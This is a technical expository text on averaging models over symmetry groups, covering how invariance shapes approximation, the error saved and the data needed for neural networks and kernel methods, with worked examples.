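If the first layer of a deep network multiplies the input by a matrix W, then transforming the input by g has the same effect as replacing W with Wg. Averaging the network over a group G therefore means averaging the outputs of |G| networks with different first-layer weights and identical later layers. Because the later layers are nonlinear, we usually cannot merge these networks into a smaller or simpler one, so computing the average takes one run per group element.

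With equivariant layers, the whole network doesn't have to run for every group element g. Suppose f(x) = v(u(x)), where u is equivariant, so that f(gx) = v(ψ(g)u(x)). Then u runs once, and only v has to run for every g. If v is linear, averaging it over the group amounts to averaging its weights, which for shifts gives global average pooling. A convolutional network can therefore have many layers before the pooling step and still need only one run.

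### Where to place the average

One can also average the input instead of the output. Averaging an image over all shifts replaces every pixel with the image's mean brightness, so the network receives no other information.

Averaging the weights makes each layer equivariant, but it requires choosing how the group acts on the hidden units. For example, if the group permutes both inputs and outputs, averaging an n×n weight matrix replaces each diagonal entry with the mean of the diagonal entries, and each off-diagonal entry with the mean of the off-diagonal entries. The averaged matrix therefore has two distinct weights, the same number that Bloem-Reddy and Teh give for a permutation-equivariant layer. Elesedy and Zaidi note that the actions on the hidden layers must also commute with the activation function, as permutations do with ReLU.

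The wrong choice of action can destroy a correct network. The network

|x₁ − x₂| = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂ − x₁)

is already invariant under swapping the inputs, so averaging its output changes nothing. But if we assume that the swap leaves each hidden unit in place and average their weights accordingly, (1,−1) and (−1,1) both become (0,0), and the network always returns 0. If the swap also exchanges the hidden units, the weight matrix is already equivariant and stays as it is.

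A Bayesian neural network has a probability distribution over weights instead of a single set of weights, and its prediction is the mean output over that distribution. *Equivariance and Augmentation for Bayesian Neural Networks* (Dong, Flinth and Gerken, 2026) symmetrizes this distribution, assuming that transforming the weights can compensate for transforming the input. If the distribution is invariant under these weight transformations, the mean prediction is exactly equivariant, or invariant if the group leaves outputs unchanged, even if the individual networks are not. In practice one averages finitely many draws, so a small error remains. The paper tests three ways of symmetrizing the distribution during training on image classification. One, orbit expansion, improved both accuracy and equivariance over the baseline.

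Averaging hidden features over the group gives the later layers several invariant numbers to combine. For example, averaging the feature φ(x₁) over all n! permutations gives the mean of φ(x₁), …, φ(xₙ), which takes only n evaluations of φ. Deep Sets uses the sum, which is n times this mean. If the later layers are linear, averaging the features gives the same result as averaging the output, but in general the two results differ.

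### Scores, probabilities and votes

A binary classifier computes a score s, predicts yes if s > 0, and assigns yes the probability 1/(1 + e^(−s)). One can average the scores over the group, average the probabilities, or take a majority vote of the predictions for the transformed inputs. All three results are invariant, but they can lead to different predictions.

Let the target be "yes" if x₁x₂² + x₂x₃² + x₃x₁² > 24. This inequality is true on the orbit of (3,1,2) under cyclic shifts and false on the orbit of (2,1,3). Suppose the network's score is s(x) = x₁x₂² − 8.

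| Orbit | Correct answer | Scores | Mean score | Mean probability of yes | Votes for yes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3,1,2) | Yes | −5, 10, −4 | 1/3 | 0.34 | 1 of 3 |
| (2,1,3) | No | −6, 4, 1 | −1/3 | 0.57 | 2 of 3 |

Averaging the scores gives the correct answer on both orbits, but averaging probabilities and voting give the wrong answer on both. With the opposite target, the results would be reversed. If the classifier's answer is already invariant, all the scores on an orbit lie on the same side of zero, as in the proof of Minsky and Papert's theorem, so the three methods agree.

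Scores are unbounded, so one extreme value can outweigh all the others. If the probabilities on an orbit are 0.9, 0.9 and 0.0001, their mean is 0.60, but averaging the scores gives a probability of 0.17. This helps if the extreme score is justified, but hurts if it comes from an orientation that was absent from the training data.

The usual training loss is minus the logarithm of the probability assigned to the correct class. It is convex in the probability and also in the score, so averaging either one over the orbit gives a loss no larger than the mean loss over the orbit. The error rate has no such guarantee. In the table, a single run on a randomly shifted input is wrong with probability 2/3, and voting raises the error probability to 1.

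As with ReLU, averaging before the nonlinearity gives a different result from averaging after it. The score x₁ − x₂ averages to 0 on both orbits, but the mean probability is 0.47 on the first and 0.53 on the second.

### The maximum over the orbit

The maximum of f(gx) over all g is also invariant, because every point of an orbit gives the same set of values. Replacing the mean over positions with the maximum turns global average pooling into global max pooling. If a filter responds with strength r at one of d positions and not at all elsewhere, the mean is r/d and the maximum is r. The maximum is therefore well suited to detecting whether a pattern occurs anywhere, while the mean is well suited to measuring how much of it there is.

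The maximum of a linear function over an orbit can distinguish orbits that its average cannot. The maximum of x₁ − x₂ is 2 on the orbit of (3,1,2) and 1 on that of (2,1,3), although the average is 0 on both. Functions of the form max ⟨w,gx⟩, where the maximum is over g, are called max filters. *Quantitative Approximation Rates for Group Equivariant Learning* (Siegel, Hordan et al., 2026) lists models based on them among the bi-Lipschitz invariant models for finite groups. Bi-Lipschitz means that the distance between two outputs is within constant factors of the distance between the corresponding orbits, which rules out the numerical instability of some invariant polynomials.

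Unlike the average, the maximum is not linear, and it turns errors of both signs into an upward bias. Suppose the target is 0 and a network returns x₁ − x₂. The mean squared error over the six points of the two orbits is 2. Averaging reduces it to 0, but taking the maximum raises it to (4 + 1)/2 = 2.5.

### Averaged networks can approximate every continuous invariant function

The argument given earlier for invariant polynomials also works for networks. Let f* be a continuous invariant target on a compact set K that the group maps to itself. By the universal approximation theorem, some ReLU network f is within ε of f* everywhere on K. Since Sf* = f*, the average satisfies

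|Sf − f*| = |S(f − f*)| ≤ ε on K.

The bound also holds for the maximum, since a maximum of numbers within ε of f*(x) is itself within ε of f*(x).

Averaging may leave the largest error unchanged, for instance if f = f* + ε. If the input distribution is invariant, averaging removes everything that the non-invariant part f⊥ contributes to the squared error. Mei and colleagues conclude that, for shift-invariant targets, the convolutional network above is at least as powerful as the network it averages, with the same number of parameters.

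The universal approximation theorem already holds for two-layer networks with biases, so a single convolutional layer with biases and full-length filters, followed by global average pooling and a linear combination, can approximate every continuous shift-invariant function. Filters of length 1 are not enough, because the network's output then does not depend on the order of the pixels, so it cannot distinguish (3,1,2) from (2,1,3).

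In *Statistical Learning Guarantees for Group-Invariant Barron Functions* (2025), Yang and Zhu credit Dmitry Yarotsky's 2018 work with establishing universal approximation for invariant networks. They note that Yarotsky did not address whether invariance improves the rate of approximation, which is how quickly the error falls as the network grows.

### How large does the network have to be?

Siegel and colleagues study targets that satisfy |f*(x) − f*(y)| ≤ C|x − y|^α for some 0 < α ≤ 1. On inputs with N coordinates, an ordinary ReLU network needs about (1/ε)^(N/(2α)) parameters to come within ε of every such target, up to logarithmic factors. If the target is invariant, its value at one point determines its values on that point's whole orbit, so one would expect the exponent to depend on the dimension of the set of orbits instead of N.

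For a finite group, the two dimensions are the same, so the exponent does not change. For n points in space under rotations, reflections and translations, the dimension falls from 3n to 3n − 6. With ten points and α = 1, the exponent falls from 15 to 12. Halving the error then multiplies the number of parameters by about 4,000 instead of about 33,000.

Siegel and colleagues prove that ordinary ReLU networks also achieve the smaller exponent, without built-in invariance. Deep Sets, transformers without position information, and networks that average over frames achieve the expected exponents for their symmetries, but these are no better than the exponents for ordinary networks. Group averages of ReLU networks also match this rate on an invariant domain, because averaging preserves the error bound and adds no parameters. The rates leave out constant factors, which can be very large, and Siegel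 and colleagues caution that the rates may be too coarse to reveal differences between models of realistic size. Siegel and colleagues also do not yet have rates for several popular rotation-equivariant architectures.

Yang and Zhu do keep track of a constant factor. They consider two-layer networks and targets that are Barron functions, meaning that f*(x) is the expected output of a random hidden unit aσ(⟨w,x⟩ + b) whose parameters (a,w,b) follow some distribution ρ. One can approximate such a target by drawing m hidden units from ρ and taking the mean of their outputs. For an invariant target and a finite group, one can first average each unit over the group, which doesn't change the expected output but may reduce the variance. For ReLU units and inputs with coordinates between −1 and 1, Yang and Zhu prove that some averaged network with m units satisfies

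‖f* − Sf_m‖² ≤ 3δB²/m,

where B, the Barron norm of f*, measures how large the parameters have to be. Without averaging, the bound is the same with δ = 1.

We define δ for a fixed family of allowed distributions ρ. At each input x, we divide the mean square of the averaged unit by the mean square of the original unit. Then δ is the largest value of this ratio over all inputs and all allowed ρ, capped at 1.

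Quarter turns of the square [−1,1]² give an example with a small δ. Let a = 1 and b = −3/2, and let w take the values (1,1), (−1,1), (−1,−1) and (1,−1) with equal probability. Each hidden unit is nonzero only near one corner of the square, and a quarter turn moves this region to the next corner. At the corner (1,1), the original unit equals 1/2 with probability 1/4 and 0 otherwise, so its mean square is 1/16. The averaged unit always equals 1/8, so its mean square is 1/64. The ratio is 1/4 here and at every other input where it is defined, so δ = 1/4 = 1/|G|.

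Changing the bias to b = 1 gives δ = 1. The quarter turns fix the origin, so every unit outputs 1 there both before and after averaging. In general, δ = 1 whenever some allowed distribution gives units that are nonzero at an input fixed by the whole group. Permutations, for example, fix every input whose coordinates are all equal.

Yang and Zhu attribute small values of δ to the lack of overlap between a unit and its transformed versions, but δ is small only if the weights are also spread evenly over those versions. If the family in the corner example also allowed a distribution that always gives w = (1,1), the original unit would be 0 at (−1,−1) while the averaged unit would still be 1/8, so the ratio there would be infinite and δ would be 1.

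Even in the best case, the bound implies a saving in parameters but not in computation. Averaging m hidden units over the group requires evaluating m|G| units. An ordinary network with m|G| units has the bound 3B²/(m|G|), which equals the averaged network's bound when δ = 1/|G|.

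## How much data and error does invariance save?

A designer can introduce invariance after training, by averaging the trained function over the group, or during training, by using an invariant model or adding transformed copies of the examples. Averaging after training reduces the squared error by exactly the mean square of f⊥, the non-invariant part of the function. Introducing invariance during training can reduce the error much more, because there are then fewer unknown coefficients to determine from the examples.

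### The error that averaging removes

Suppose that the label of an input X is Y = f*(X) + ξ, where the target f* and the input distribution μ are invariant and the noise ξ is independent of X, with mean 0 and variance σ². The test error of a predictor f is

R(f) = E[(Y − f(X))²] = σ² + ‖f* − f‖².

No predictor can avoid the first term, so we call ‖f* − f‖² the excess error. Since f* is invariant, the orthogonal decomposition derived earlier gives ‖f* − f‖² = ‖f* − Sf‖² + ‖f⊥‖², and hence

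R(f) − R(Sf) = ‖f⊥‖².

Elesedy and Zaidi prove this identity for every f with finite mean square, however it was obtained, and also for equivariant targets. The identity applies to the common practice of averaging a network's predictions over random transformations of a test image, which approximates Sf. The gain depends only on how much f varies along orbits, so it is zero for an invariant f, even if f is inaccurate.

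Most earlier theory compared upper bounds on the test errors of invariant and unrestricted models. As Elesedy and Zaidi point out, a smaller upper bound does not prove that the error is smaller, because ordinary training might already favor invariant functions. The identity does prove a strict gain for every f that is not invariant.

The formula for the difference in error between f and Sf assumes squared error and an invariant μ. Elesedy (2023) notes in *Symmetry and Generalisation in Machine Learning* that if μ is not invariant, the difference has a second term, 2⟨Sf − f*, f⊥⟩. For two-class classification, Elesedy obtains a weaker result. If f* is the true probability of one class, the error rate of f exceeds the best possible rate by at most 2‖f − f*‖. Averaging lowers this bound but not necessarily the error rate.

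### Least squares with ten inputs

In linear regression we can compute the gain exactly. Let f*(x) = θᵀx be invariant under a group of orthogonal matrices, let the d inputs be independent standard normal variables, and fit f(x) = wᵀx to n examples by least squares, with n > d + 1. If Z is the n×d matrix of training inputs and ξ is the vector of noise in their labels, then

w = θ + (ZᵀZ)⁻¹Zᵀξ.

Given Z, the error w − θ has mean 0 and covariance σ²(ZᵀZ)⁻¹. For normal inputs, the mean of (ZᵀZ)⁻¹ is the identity matrix divided by n − d − 1. Each of the d directions in the space of weights therefore contributes σ²/(n − d − 1) to the expected excess error, for a total of dσ²/(n − d − 1).

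Averaging f over the group projects w onto the space of invariant weight vectors. Since θ already lies in this space, the projection removes only error, namely the error in all the directions orthogonal to it. If there are a such directions, the expected saving is

σ²a/(n − d − 1),

which is the formula that Elesedy and Zaidi prove.

With d = 10, n = 31 and σ² = 1, ordinary least squares has an excess error of d/(n − d − 1) = 10/20 = 0.5. Under permutations of the inputs, the only invariant weight vectors are the multiples of (1, …, 1), so a = 9 and averaging reduces this error by 9/20. Under a reflection that changes the sign of x₁, the invariant weight vectors are those whose first entry is 0, so a = 1 and the reduction is 1/20.

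| Symmetry | Free weights in an invariant model | Excess error of least squares | After averaging | Fitting only invariant weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permutations | 1 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 1/29 ≈ 0.034 |
| One reflection | 9 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 9/21 ≈ 0.43 |

Without averaging, reaching an excess error of 0.05 would take 211 examples. Averaging over the 10 cyclic shifts of the ten inputs saves as much as averaging over all 3,628,800 permutations, because both groups have the same invariant linear functions.

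The last column is for a model that is invariant from the start. For permutations, this means fitting the single weight t in t(x₁ + … + x₁₀), and the formula for the excess error with d = 1 gives 1/(31 − 1 − 1). This error is lower than with averaging afterwards because all 31 examples go into estimating one number.

The saving can be larger for equivariant targets. Suppose that permutations act on ten inputs and ten outputs, and that each output has independent noise of variance 1. A general linear map has 100 weights, but the equivariant linear maps form a space of dimension 2. With 31 examples, averaging therefore lowers the total excess error from 100/20 = 5 to 2/20 = 0.1.

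### Fewer examples than weights

If n < d, many weight vectors fit the training data perfectly. Elesedy and Zaidi consider the shortest one, which gradient descent favors in linear models. Without noise, this is the projection of θ onto the space that the n training inputs span. For n < d − 1, averaging then lowers the expected error by

a|θ|² · n(d − n)/(d(d − 1)(d + 2)).

With d = 10, n = 5, |θ| = 1 and permutation symmetry, the error before averaging is 1 − n/d = 0.5. Averaging reduces this by 9 · 25/1080 ≈ 0.21, to 0.29. An invariant model has only one weight, t, to fit, and without noise a single example determines it exactly. The five examples therefore contain all the information about the target, but ordinary least squares does not use it, and averaging afterwards cannot recover it.

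Noise adds a term σ²an/(d(d − n − 1)) to the saving. For n between d − 1 and d + 1, the expected saving is infinite because ZᵀZ is often close to singular, so small label errors cause large errors in the weights.

### Averaging a kernel over the group

Kernel methods fit nonlinear functions but are still simple enough to analyze exactly. A kernel k(x,y) measures how similar two inputs are, and the predictor is a weighted sum of similarities to the training inputs,

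f(x) = α₁k(x,x₁) + … + αₙk(x,xₙ).

Kernel ridge regression fits the function f that minimizes Σ(f(xᵢ) − yᵢ)² + ρ‖f‖²_H, where the second term penalizes complicated functions. The solution is f(x) = Σαᵢk(xᵢ,x) with α = (K + ρI)⁻¹y, where K is the matrix of similarities k(xᵢ,xⱼ). Its squared norm is ‖f‖²_H = αᵀKα.

To make this method invariant, one averages the kernel:

k̄(x,y) = ∫ k(x,gy) dλ(g).

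If k(gx,gy) = k(x,y) for all g, then k̄ is invariant in both arguments, so every weighted sum of the functions k̄(x,xᵢ) is invariant in x. Elesedy's *Provably Strict Generalisation Benefit for Invariance in Kernel Methods* identifies k̄ as a Haar integration kernel, which Haasdonk, Vossen and Burkhardt introduced in 2005. For example, averaging the linear kernel xᵀy over permutations gives d·x̄·ȳ, where x̄ and ȳ are the coordinate means. Ridge regression with this kernel fits the single weight t from the least-squares example.

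Averaging a trained kernel predictor gives

(Sf)(x) = α₁k̄(x,x₁) + … + αₙk̄(x,xₙ),

with the old coefficients α = (K + ρI)⁻¹y. Training with the averaged kernel uses the same functions k̄(x,xᵢ) but computes new coefficients from the matrix of values k̄(xᵢ,xⱼ). The two approaches differ only in these coefficients.

Elesedy proves a lower bound for the gain from averaging afterwards. Let M be the largest value of k(x,x), and let D be the mean square of k(X,X′) − k̄(X,X′) for two independent inputs. For an invariant target and invariant inputs, the expected saving is at least

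σ²D/(√n·M + ρ/√n)².

It is therefore positive whenever the labels are noisy and the kernel can represent non-invariant functions. But the bound falls as 1/n and can be loose. For the linear kernel xᵀy/10 on a sphere of radius √10 with permutation symmetry, D = 0.09 and M = 1, so the bound is about 0.09σ²/n for small ρ. In the least-squares example, the saving is close to 9σ²/n for large n.

### Counting the polynomials left to learn

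Mei and colleagues compare a standard kernel, which depends only on the inner product of its two inputs, with its group average. The inputs have large dimension d and are drawn uniformly from either the sphere of radius √d or the set of vectors with entries ±1. The number of examples n lies between two powers of d.

Any target splits into orthogonal parts of degree 0, 1, 2 and so on, where the part of degree k is a polynomial orthogonal to all polynomials of lower degree. There are about d^k/k! independent polynomials of degree k, and each has a coefficient that must be estimated from the data. If n is well above d^ℓ and well below d^(ℓ+1), the standard kernel learns the parts up to degree ℓ almost perfectly and almost nothing of the rest.

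An averaged kernel has to determine only the coefficients of invariant polynomials. Suppose that for every degree k ≥ 1,

(dimension of all degree-k polynomials) / (dimension of the invariant ones)

grows like d^α. Mei and colleagues then say that the group has degeneracy α. Their definition prints this ratio in a form that looks like the dimension of a quotient space, but the proof divides one dimension by the other. For α ≤ 1, they prove that the averaged kernel learns the parts up to degree ℓ once n is well above d^(ℓ−α), so invariance saves a factor of d^α in examples. The result holds for each invariant target, not only for the hardest one. They also prove the same saving in the number of hidden units for two-layer networks whose first-layer weights are random and stay fixed.

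The counting method from the trace formula gives the ratio for cyclic shifts of d = 30 coordinates on the sphere.

| Degree | All polynomials | Shift-invariant polynomials | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 1 | 30 |
| 2 | 464 | 15 | 30.9 |
| 3 | 4,930 | 165 | 29.9 |

The ratio is close to d at every degree, so α = 1. For a square image with d pixels, shifts in both directions also have α = 1. If only horizontal shifts leave the target unchanged, α = 1/2. For a 28×28 image, the predicted saving is of order 784 for shifts in both directions and 28 for horizontal shifts alone.

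In these cases the saving matches the size of the group, but this is not true in general. Under all permutations of 30 coordinates, only 1, 1 and 2 invariant polynomials remain at degrees 1, 2 and 3, so the ratios are 30, 464 and 2,465. These ratios are negligible compared with the 30! ≈ 2.7 × 10³² permutations. They also increase with the degree, so no single α describes this group.

### Simulated polynomials and shifted digits

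Mei and colleagues tested the theory on synthetic inputs on the sphere with d = 30 and noiseless labels from three shift-invariant targets, proportional to Σxᵢ, Σxᵢxᵢ₊₁ and Σxᵢxᵢ₊₁xᵢ₊₂. They used a kernel derived from a five-layer ReLU network and averaged the test errors over ten runs. With the standard kernel, the error dropped when n was of order d, d² and d³ for the three targets. With the averaged kernel, it dropped when n was of order 1, d and d². For the cubic target at d = 30, this reduces the number of examples from roughly 27,000 to 900, ignoring constant factors.

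Another experiment used MNIST, which contains 70,000 images of handwritten digits with 28×28 pixels. Every training and test image was shifted horizontally and vertically by random amounts, with wrap-around, so that the data were invariant to shifts by construction. The kernel averaged over all 784 shifts reached the same classification error as the standard kernel with far fewer examples.

The pixels of an image are far from independent, so the saving was not simply 784. Most of the variation in the digits lies in coarse patterns, which correspond to low frequencies in the Fourier transform. Mei and colleagues therefore kept only the T strongest frequencies, with T between 20 and 784, and measured the distance between the two error curves on a logarithmic scale of n. The estimated saving grew in proportion to T when T was small and then leveled off, as expected if the additional frequencies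 carry little variance. The agreement is only qualitative, because the theory assumes uniform inputs, but it suggests that d should stand for the effective number of dimensions in the data rather than the number of pixels.

### Why averaging a standard kernel predictor afterwards gains so little

In the same high-dimensional setting, Mei and colleagues prove that averaging a standard kernel predictor after training barely improves it. The identity R(f) − R(Sf) = ‖f⊥‖² explains why. If n is well between d^ℓ and d^(ℓ+1), the trained predictor is

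f = P_ℓf* + e,

where P_ℓf* is the part of the target up to degree ℓ and e has a small mean square. Taking this part commutes with averaging, so S(P_ℓf*) = P_ℓ(Sf*) = P_ℓf*. The learned part is therefore already invariant, and f⊥ = e⊥. Averaging saves only ‖e⊥‖², which is at most ‖e‖² and hence close to zero.

Nearly all the remaining error comes from the part of the target above degree ℓ. The predictor contains almost nothing of this part, so averaging the predictor barely reduces the error. Suppose d = 30, n = 200 and the target is proportional to Σxᵢxᵢ₊₁. According to the theory, the standard kernel has too few examples to learn the coefficients of the 464 quadratic polynomials, so it predicts approximately 0 everywhere, and averaging that prediction over all shifts still gives approximately 0. The averaged kernel has only 15 quadratic coefficients to determine, and 200 examples are enough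 for that.

In the least-squares case with 31 examples, by contrast, averaging removed nine tenths of the excess error. The error there came from noise, which had pushed the weights in all ten directions, nine of them non-invariant. Averaging removes this kind of variance, but it does not reduce the bias that results when a method fails to learn part of an invariant target. Elesedy reaches the same conclusion about consistency by showing that, in the setting of Mei and colleagues, the lower bound on the gain from averaging tends to zero as d grows.

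### Training on all transformed copies

Full data augmentation replaces each example (xᵢ, yᵢ) with the |G| examples (gxᵢ, yᵢ), one for every g in a finite group G. In kernel ridge regression, augmenting the data while leaving the kernel unchanged gives exactly the same predictor as using the averaged kernel, so the predictor is invariant at all inputs, not only at the training points. Mei and colleagues credit this equivalence to a 2019 paper by Li and colleagues.

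To see why, assume that k(gx,gy) = k(x,y), and let f minimize

(1/|G|) Σᵢ Σ_g (f(gxᵢ) − yᵢ)² + ρ‖f‖²_H.

1. Replacing f(x) with f(hx) only reorders the sum over g, and it leaves ‖f‖_H unchanged because the kernel is invariant when h acts on both inputs. So the new function is also a minimizer.
2. The penalty makes the objective strictly convex, so there is only one minimizer. Hence f(hx) = f(x) for every h, and f is invariant.
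3. For an invariant function, all |G| terms belonging to one example are equal, so the objective reduces to Σᵢ(f(xᵢ) − yᵢ)² + ρ‖f‖²_H. Elesedy shows that the invariant functions in the kernel's function space are exactly the function space of k̄. Minimizing over them is therefore ridge regression with the averaged kernel.

In this setting, augmentation has the full statistical benefit of built-in invariance and is better than averaging afterwards, but it requires a much larger similarity matrix. With 1,000 images and 784 shifts, the matrix has 784,000 rows and about 6 × 10¹¹ entries. The averaged kernel's matrix has only a million entries, although each is an average over 784 shifts.

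### How far this carries over to neural networks

A neural network behaves like a kernel method if it is very wide and starts from suitable random weights. Its predictions then depend almost linearly on the small changes that training makes to the weights, and the corresponding kernel is the neural tangent kernel. Ghosh, Mei and Yu (2021), in *The Three Stages of Learning Dynamics in High-dimensional Kernel Methods*, describe gradient descent with very small steps in this limit by the equation

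df_t(x)/dt = −(1/n) Σᵢ k(x,xᵢ)(f_t(xᵢ) − yᵢ),

starting from f₀ = 0.

On a fully augmented dataset, the right-hand side also averages over the copies gxᵢ. Training starts from the zero function, which is invariant. As long as f_t is invariant, f_t(gxᵢ) = f_t(xᵢ), so averaging over g turns k into k̄ and the update is invariant too. Augmentation therefore gives the same predictions as the averaged kernel throughout training. For two-layer networks, Mei and colleagues show that this averaged kernel is the kernel of the convolutional network with global average pooling. So in the wide limit, a fully connected two-layer network trained on all shifted copies computes the same function as the corresponding convolutional network trained on the original images.

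Averaging does not make the cyclic kernel train faster. Ghosh and colleagues show that with perfect knowledge of the data distribution, the cyclic kernel and the unaveraged kernel both need a training time of order d^j to learn the degree-j part of the target. For a given number of examples, the cyclic kernel can eventually learn parts of higher degree, and so generalizes better, but fitting those parts takes longer.

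Networks of realistic width can depart from this limit because their hidden layers learn new features during training. Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge that a fixed kernel cannot describe this. The uniqueness argument also fails, because the loss is not convex in the network's weights. Transforming the input of a trained network may give a different function with the same training loss, so the network need not be invariant. In practice, training also uses a random sample of transformations instead of all of them.

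Lyle and colleagues prove that augmentation produces an invariant function for linear models with a convex loss, but they emphasize that it does not do so in general. In their experiments, the invariance that networks learned from augmentation failed on inputs outside the training distribution.

They rank averaging above augmentation, and augmentation above using neither. This is consistent with the results for kernels because their method averages the network during training too, as the averaged kernel does. With a convex loss, averaging the predictions of a fixed network cannot raise the mean loss over an orbit. If the network is already invariant, averaging changes nothing, which is why the methods tie in ridge regression.

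Lyle and colleagues also study PAC-Bayes bounds, which limit the expected test error of a network drawn at random from a distribution Q that may depend on the training data. The bound grows with the Kullback–Leibler divergence of Q from a prior distribution P fixed in advance. Averaging maps networks that differ only in their non-invariant parts to the same function, so the divergence shrinks or stays the same, even if one averages over a random sample of group elements. Augmentation leaves the divergence unchanged. These results compare upper bounds, so they do not prove that an averaged network will have a lower test error in a particular application.

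### More data in a fixed dimension

Another line of theory fixes the dimension and lets the number of examples grow without limit. A kernel method can then learn polynomials of ever higher degree, so the saving depends on the share of invariant polynomials at high degrees. Bietti, Venturi and Bruna (2021), in *On the Sample Complexity of Learning under Invariance and Geometric Stability*, compute this share for groups of permutations acting on the sphere. It is

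(1/|G|) Σ_g E[P_k(⟨gx,x⟩)],

where x is uniform on the unit sphere and P_k is a fixed polynomial of degree k with P_k(1) = 1. This is the average-trace formula divided by the dimension of the space. The identity contributes 1 to the sum, and the contribution of every other permutation tends to 0 as k grows, so the share tends to 1/|G|.

The sphere in three dimensions has 2k + 1 independent polynomials of degree k, and ⌊k/3⌋ + 1 of them are invariant under the six permutations of the three coordinates. The invariant share is 1/3 at degree 1 and 11/61 ≈ 0.18 at degree 30, and it approaches 1/6 as k grows.

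With enough data, the averaged kernel therefore performs as well as the standard kernel would with up to |G| times as many examples. Bietti and colleagues show that, under their assumptions, no method can asymptotically improve on this in the worst case. They obtain similar gains for sets of permutations that do not form a group, which they use to model small deformations.

Invariance can have the same effect as |G| times as many examples and still reduce the error only modestly. If we know only that the target on the sphere in d dimensions does not change too abruptly (a Lipschitz condition), the excess error with n examples falls like n^(−2/(d+1)). For d = 10, halving the error takes about 45 times as many examples, and invariance to all 3,628,800 permutations of the coordinates would reduce it by a factor of about 16. The full gain also requires a large sample, because the invariant share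 can be far from 1/|G| at low degrees and often approaches its limit slowly. Bietti and colleagues find that the number of examples needed for this gain can grow exponentially with the dimension.

For infinite groups, the gain takes another form. Tahmasebi and Jegelka (2023), in *The Exact Sample Complexity Gain from Invariances for Kernel Regression*, consider inputs on any compact smooth space M, such as a sphere or a torus, and targets with s square-integrable derivatives. They treat an invariant function as a function on the quotient M/G. The expected excess error of the best method is, up to constants,

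(σ² vol(M/G)/n)^(s/(s + q/2)),

where q is the dimension of the quotient and vol(M/G) its volume. A finite group divides the volume by |G| and leaves the dimension unchanged, which again amounts to having |G| times as many examples. An infinite group can lower q, and then the error falls faster as n grows.

For example, a function on a globe that is invariant to rotations about the globe's axis depends only on latitude, so q = 1 even though the surface has dimension 2. For s = 2, the error falls like n^(−4/5) instead of n^(−2/3). With a million examples, these powers are about 0.000016 and 0.0001.

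In their proof, Tahmasebi and Jegelka count the invariant waves on M (the analogues of sines and cosines) up to a given frequency. The quotient can have edges even when M has none. For example, the reflection θ → −θ folds a circle into a half circle with two ends. The invariant waves are cos mθ, whose slope is zero at both ends. Tahmasebi and Jegelka show that smooth invariant functions always have zero slope across such edges, so they count only the waves on the quotient that meet this condition. On the circle, m + 1 of the 2m + 1 waves up to frequency m are invariant, and this share tends to 1/2, the reciprocal of the group's size, as m grows.

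### Averaging afterwards with less smoothing

In a fixed dimension, averaging after training can also achieve the faster rate if one adjusts the original method. Christie and Aston (2024), in *Symmetry*, study local estimators, which predict f*(x) from the training examples within a distance h of x. For targets of smoothness β in d dimensions, the squared bias is of order h^(2β) and the variance is of order 1/(nh^d). The best choice of h balances the two and gives an error of order n^(−2β/(2β+d)).

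Averaging such an estimator over the group uses the examples near the whole orbit of x. If the orbits have dimension r, each contains on the order of h^(−r) separate neighborhoods of radius h, and averaging over them reduces the variance to order 1/(nh^(d−r)). The bias stays the same order as before, so averaging alone does not change the rate. But the lower variance permits a smaller h, which reduces the bias as well. With the new best choice of h, the error is of order

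n^(−2β/(2β+d−r)).

For rotations of three-dimensional space, the orbits are spheres, so d = 3 and r = 2. With β = 1, the rate improves from n^(−2/5) to n^(−2/3).

The result of Mei and colleagues therefore applies to averaging an otherwise unchanged standard kernel predictor in high dimensions, and does not show that averaging after fitting is useless in general. Christie and Aston assume that β is at least half the dimension of the orbits and that the input distribution does not concentrate where orbits have a lower dimension. Under further conditions, they prove that the faster rate is still achievable when the symmetry group is unknown and must be estimated from the data.

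### Why an infinite group may save only a factor of d

The reduction in data from invariance can be much smaller than the number of group elements. Mei and colleagues give an example with signals on a circle that contain only d frequencies. The target is invariant under a shift by any real amount, so the group is infinite, but α = 1 and the averaged kernel reduces the number of examples needed by only a factor of order d.

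We can see this by counting polynomials in the Fourier coefficients of the signal. Let d be odd, and let c_p be the coefficient of frequency p, for p from −(d−1)/2 to (d−1)/2. Shifting the signal by u multiplies c_p by e^(−2πipu). It therefore multiplies a product of k coefficients by e^(−2πiu(p₁+…+p_k)), and averaging over u gives zero unless the frequencies add up to 0. For k = 2, the products that survive are c_p·c_(−p). They make up (d + 1)/2 of the d(d + 1)/2 products, which is exactly one in d. For any fixed k, the sum of the frequencies can take roughly kd values, so the surviving share is still of order 1/d.

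If the group contains only the d shifts by multiples of 1/d, averaging keeps the products whose frequencies add up to a multiple of d, which is about one product in d at every degree. At low degrees, the infinite group therefore leaves nearly as many invariant polynomials as this finite one. At high degrees it leaves fewer, because the possible sums spread over a range that grows with the degree k. The share of products with sum exactly 0 then falls like 1/k, while the share for the finite group stays near 1/d.

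In high dimensions, the kernel can learn only low-degree components from a sample of realistic size, and both groups save a factor of about d. If the dimension is fixed and the sample keeps growing, the kernel learns components of higher and higher degree. The saving from the finite group then stays near d, while the saving from the infinite group grows without limit. This growth corresponds to the reduction in dimension that Tahmasebi and Jegelka find.

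## What can be done when the group is too large to sum over?

A graph on 20 nodes has 20!, or about 2.4 × 10¹⁸, relabelings. A network that processes a million graphs per second would need about 77,000 years to average its output over all the relabelings of one graph. One can instead average over a random sample of the group. For some models, one can also compute the exact average by solving linear equations instead of summing over the group.

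### Averaging over a random sample

Draw g₁, …, g_m independently from Haar measure and let

(A_m f)(x) = (f(g₁x) + … + f(g_m x))/m.

At a fixed input x, each term has mean (Sf)(x), and its variance is the variance of f along the orbit of x. The mean of m independent terms has 1/m of that variance. If the input distribution μ is invariant, averaging over x gives

E‖A_m f − Sf‖² = ‖f⊥‖²/m.

The size of the group does not appear in the formula, just as the error of an opinion poll depends on the number of people asked and hardly at all on the size of the country. The formula also holds for infinite compact groups.

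For an invariant target f*, the expected excess error is

E‖f* − A_m f‖² = ‖f* − Sf‖² + ‖f⊥‖²/m,

because A_m f has mean Sf at every input, which removes the mixed term. In the earlier least-squares example with ten inputs, averaging over all 3,628,800 permutations reduced the excess error from 0.5 to 0.05. Averaging over 10 random permutations reduces it to 0.05 + 0.45/10 = 0.095 on average, and 100 random permutations reduce it to 0.0545.

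The expected error is the same whether one draws a new sample for every input or keeps one sample for all of them. Redrawing the sample can change the prediction for the same input. A fixed sample makes predictions reproducible, but those for x and gx can still differ.

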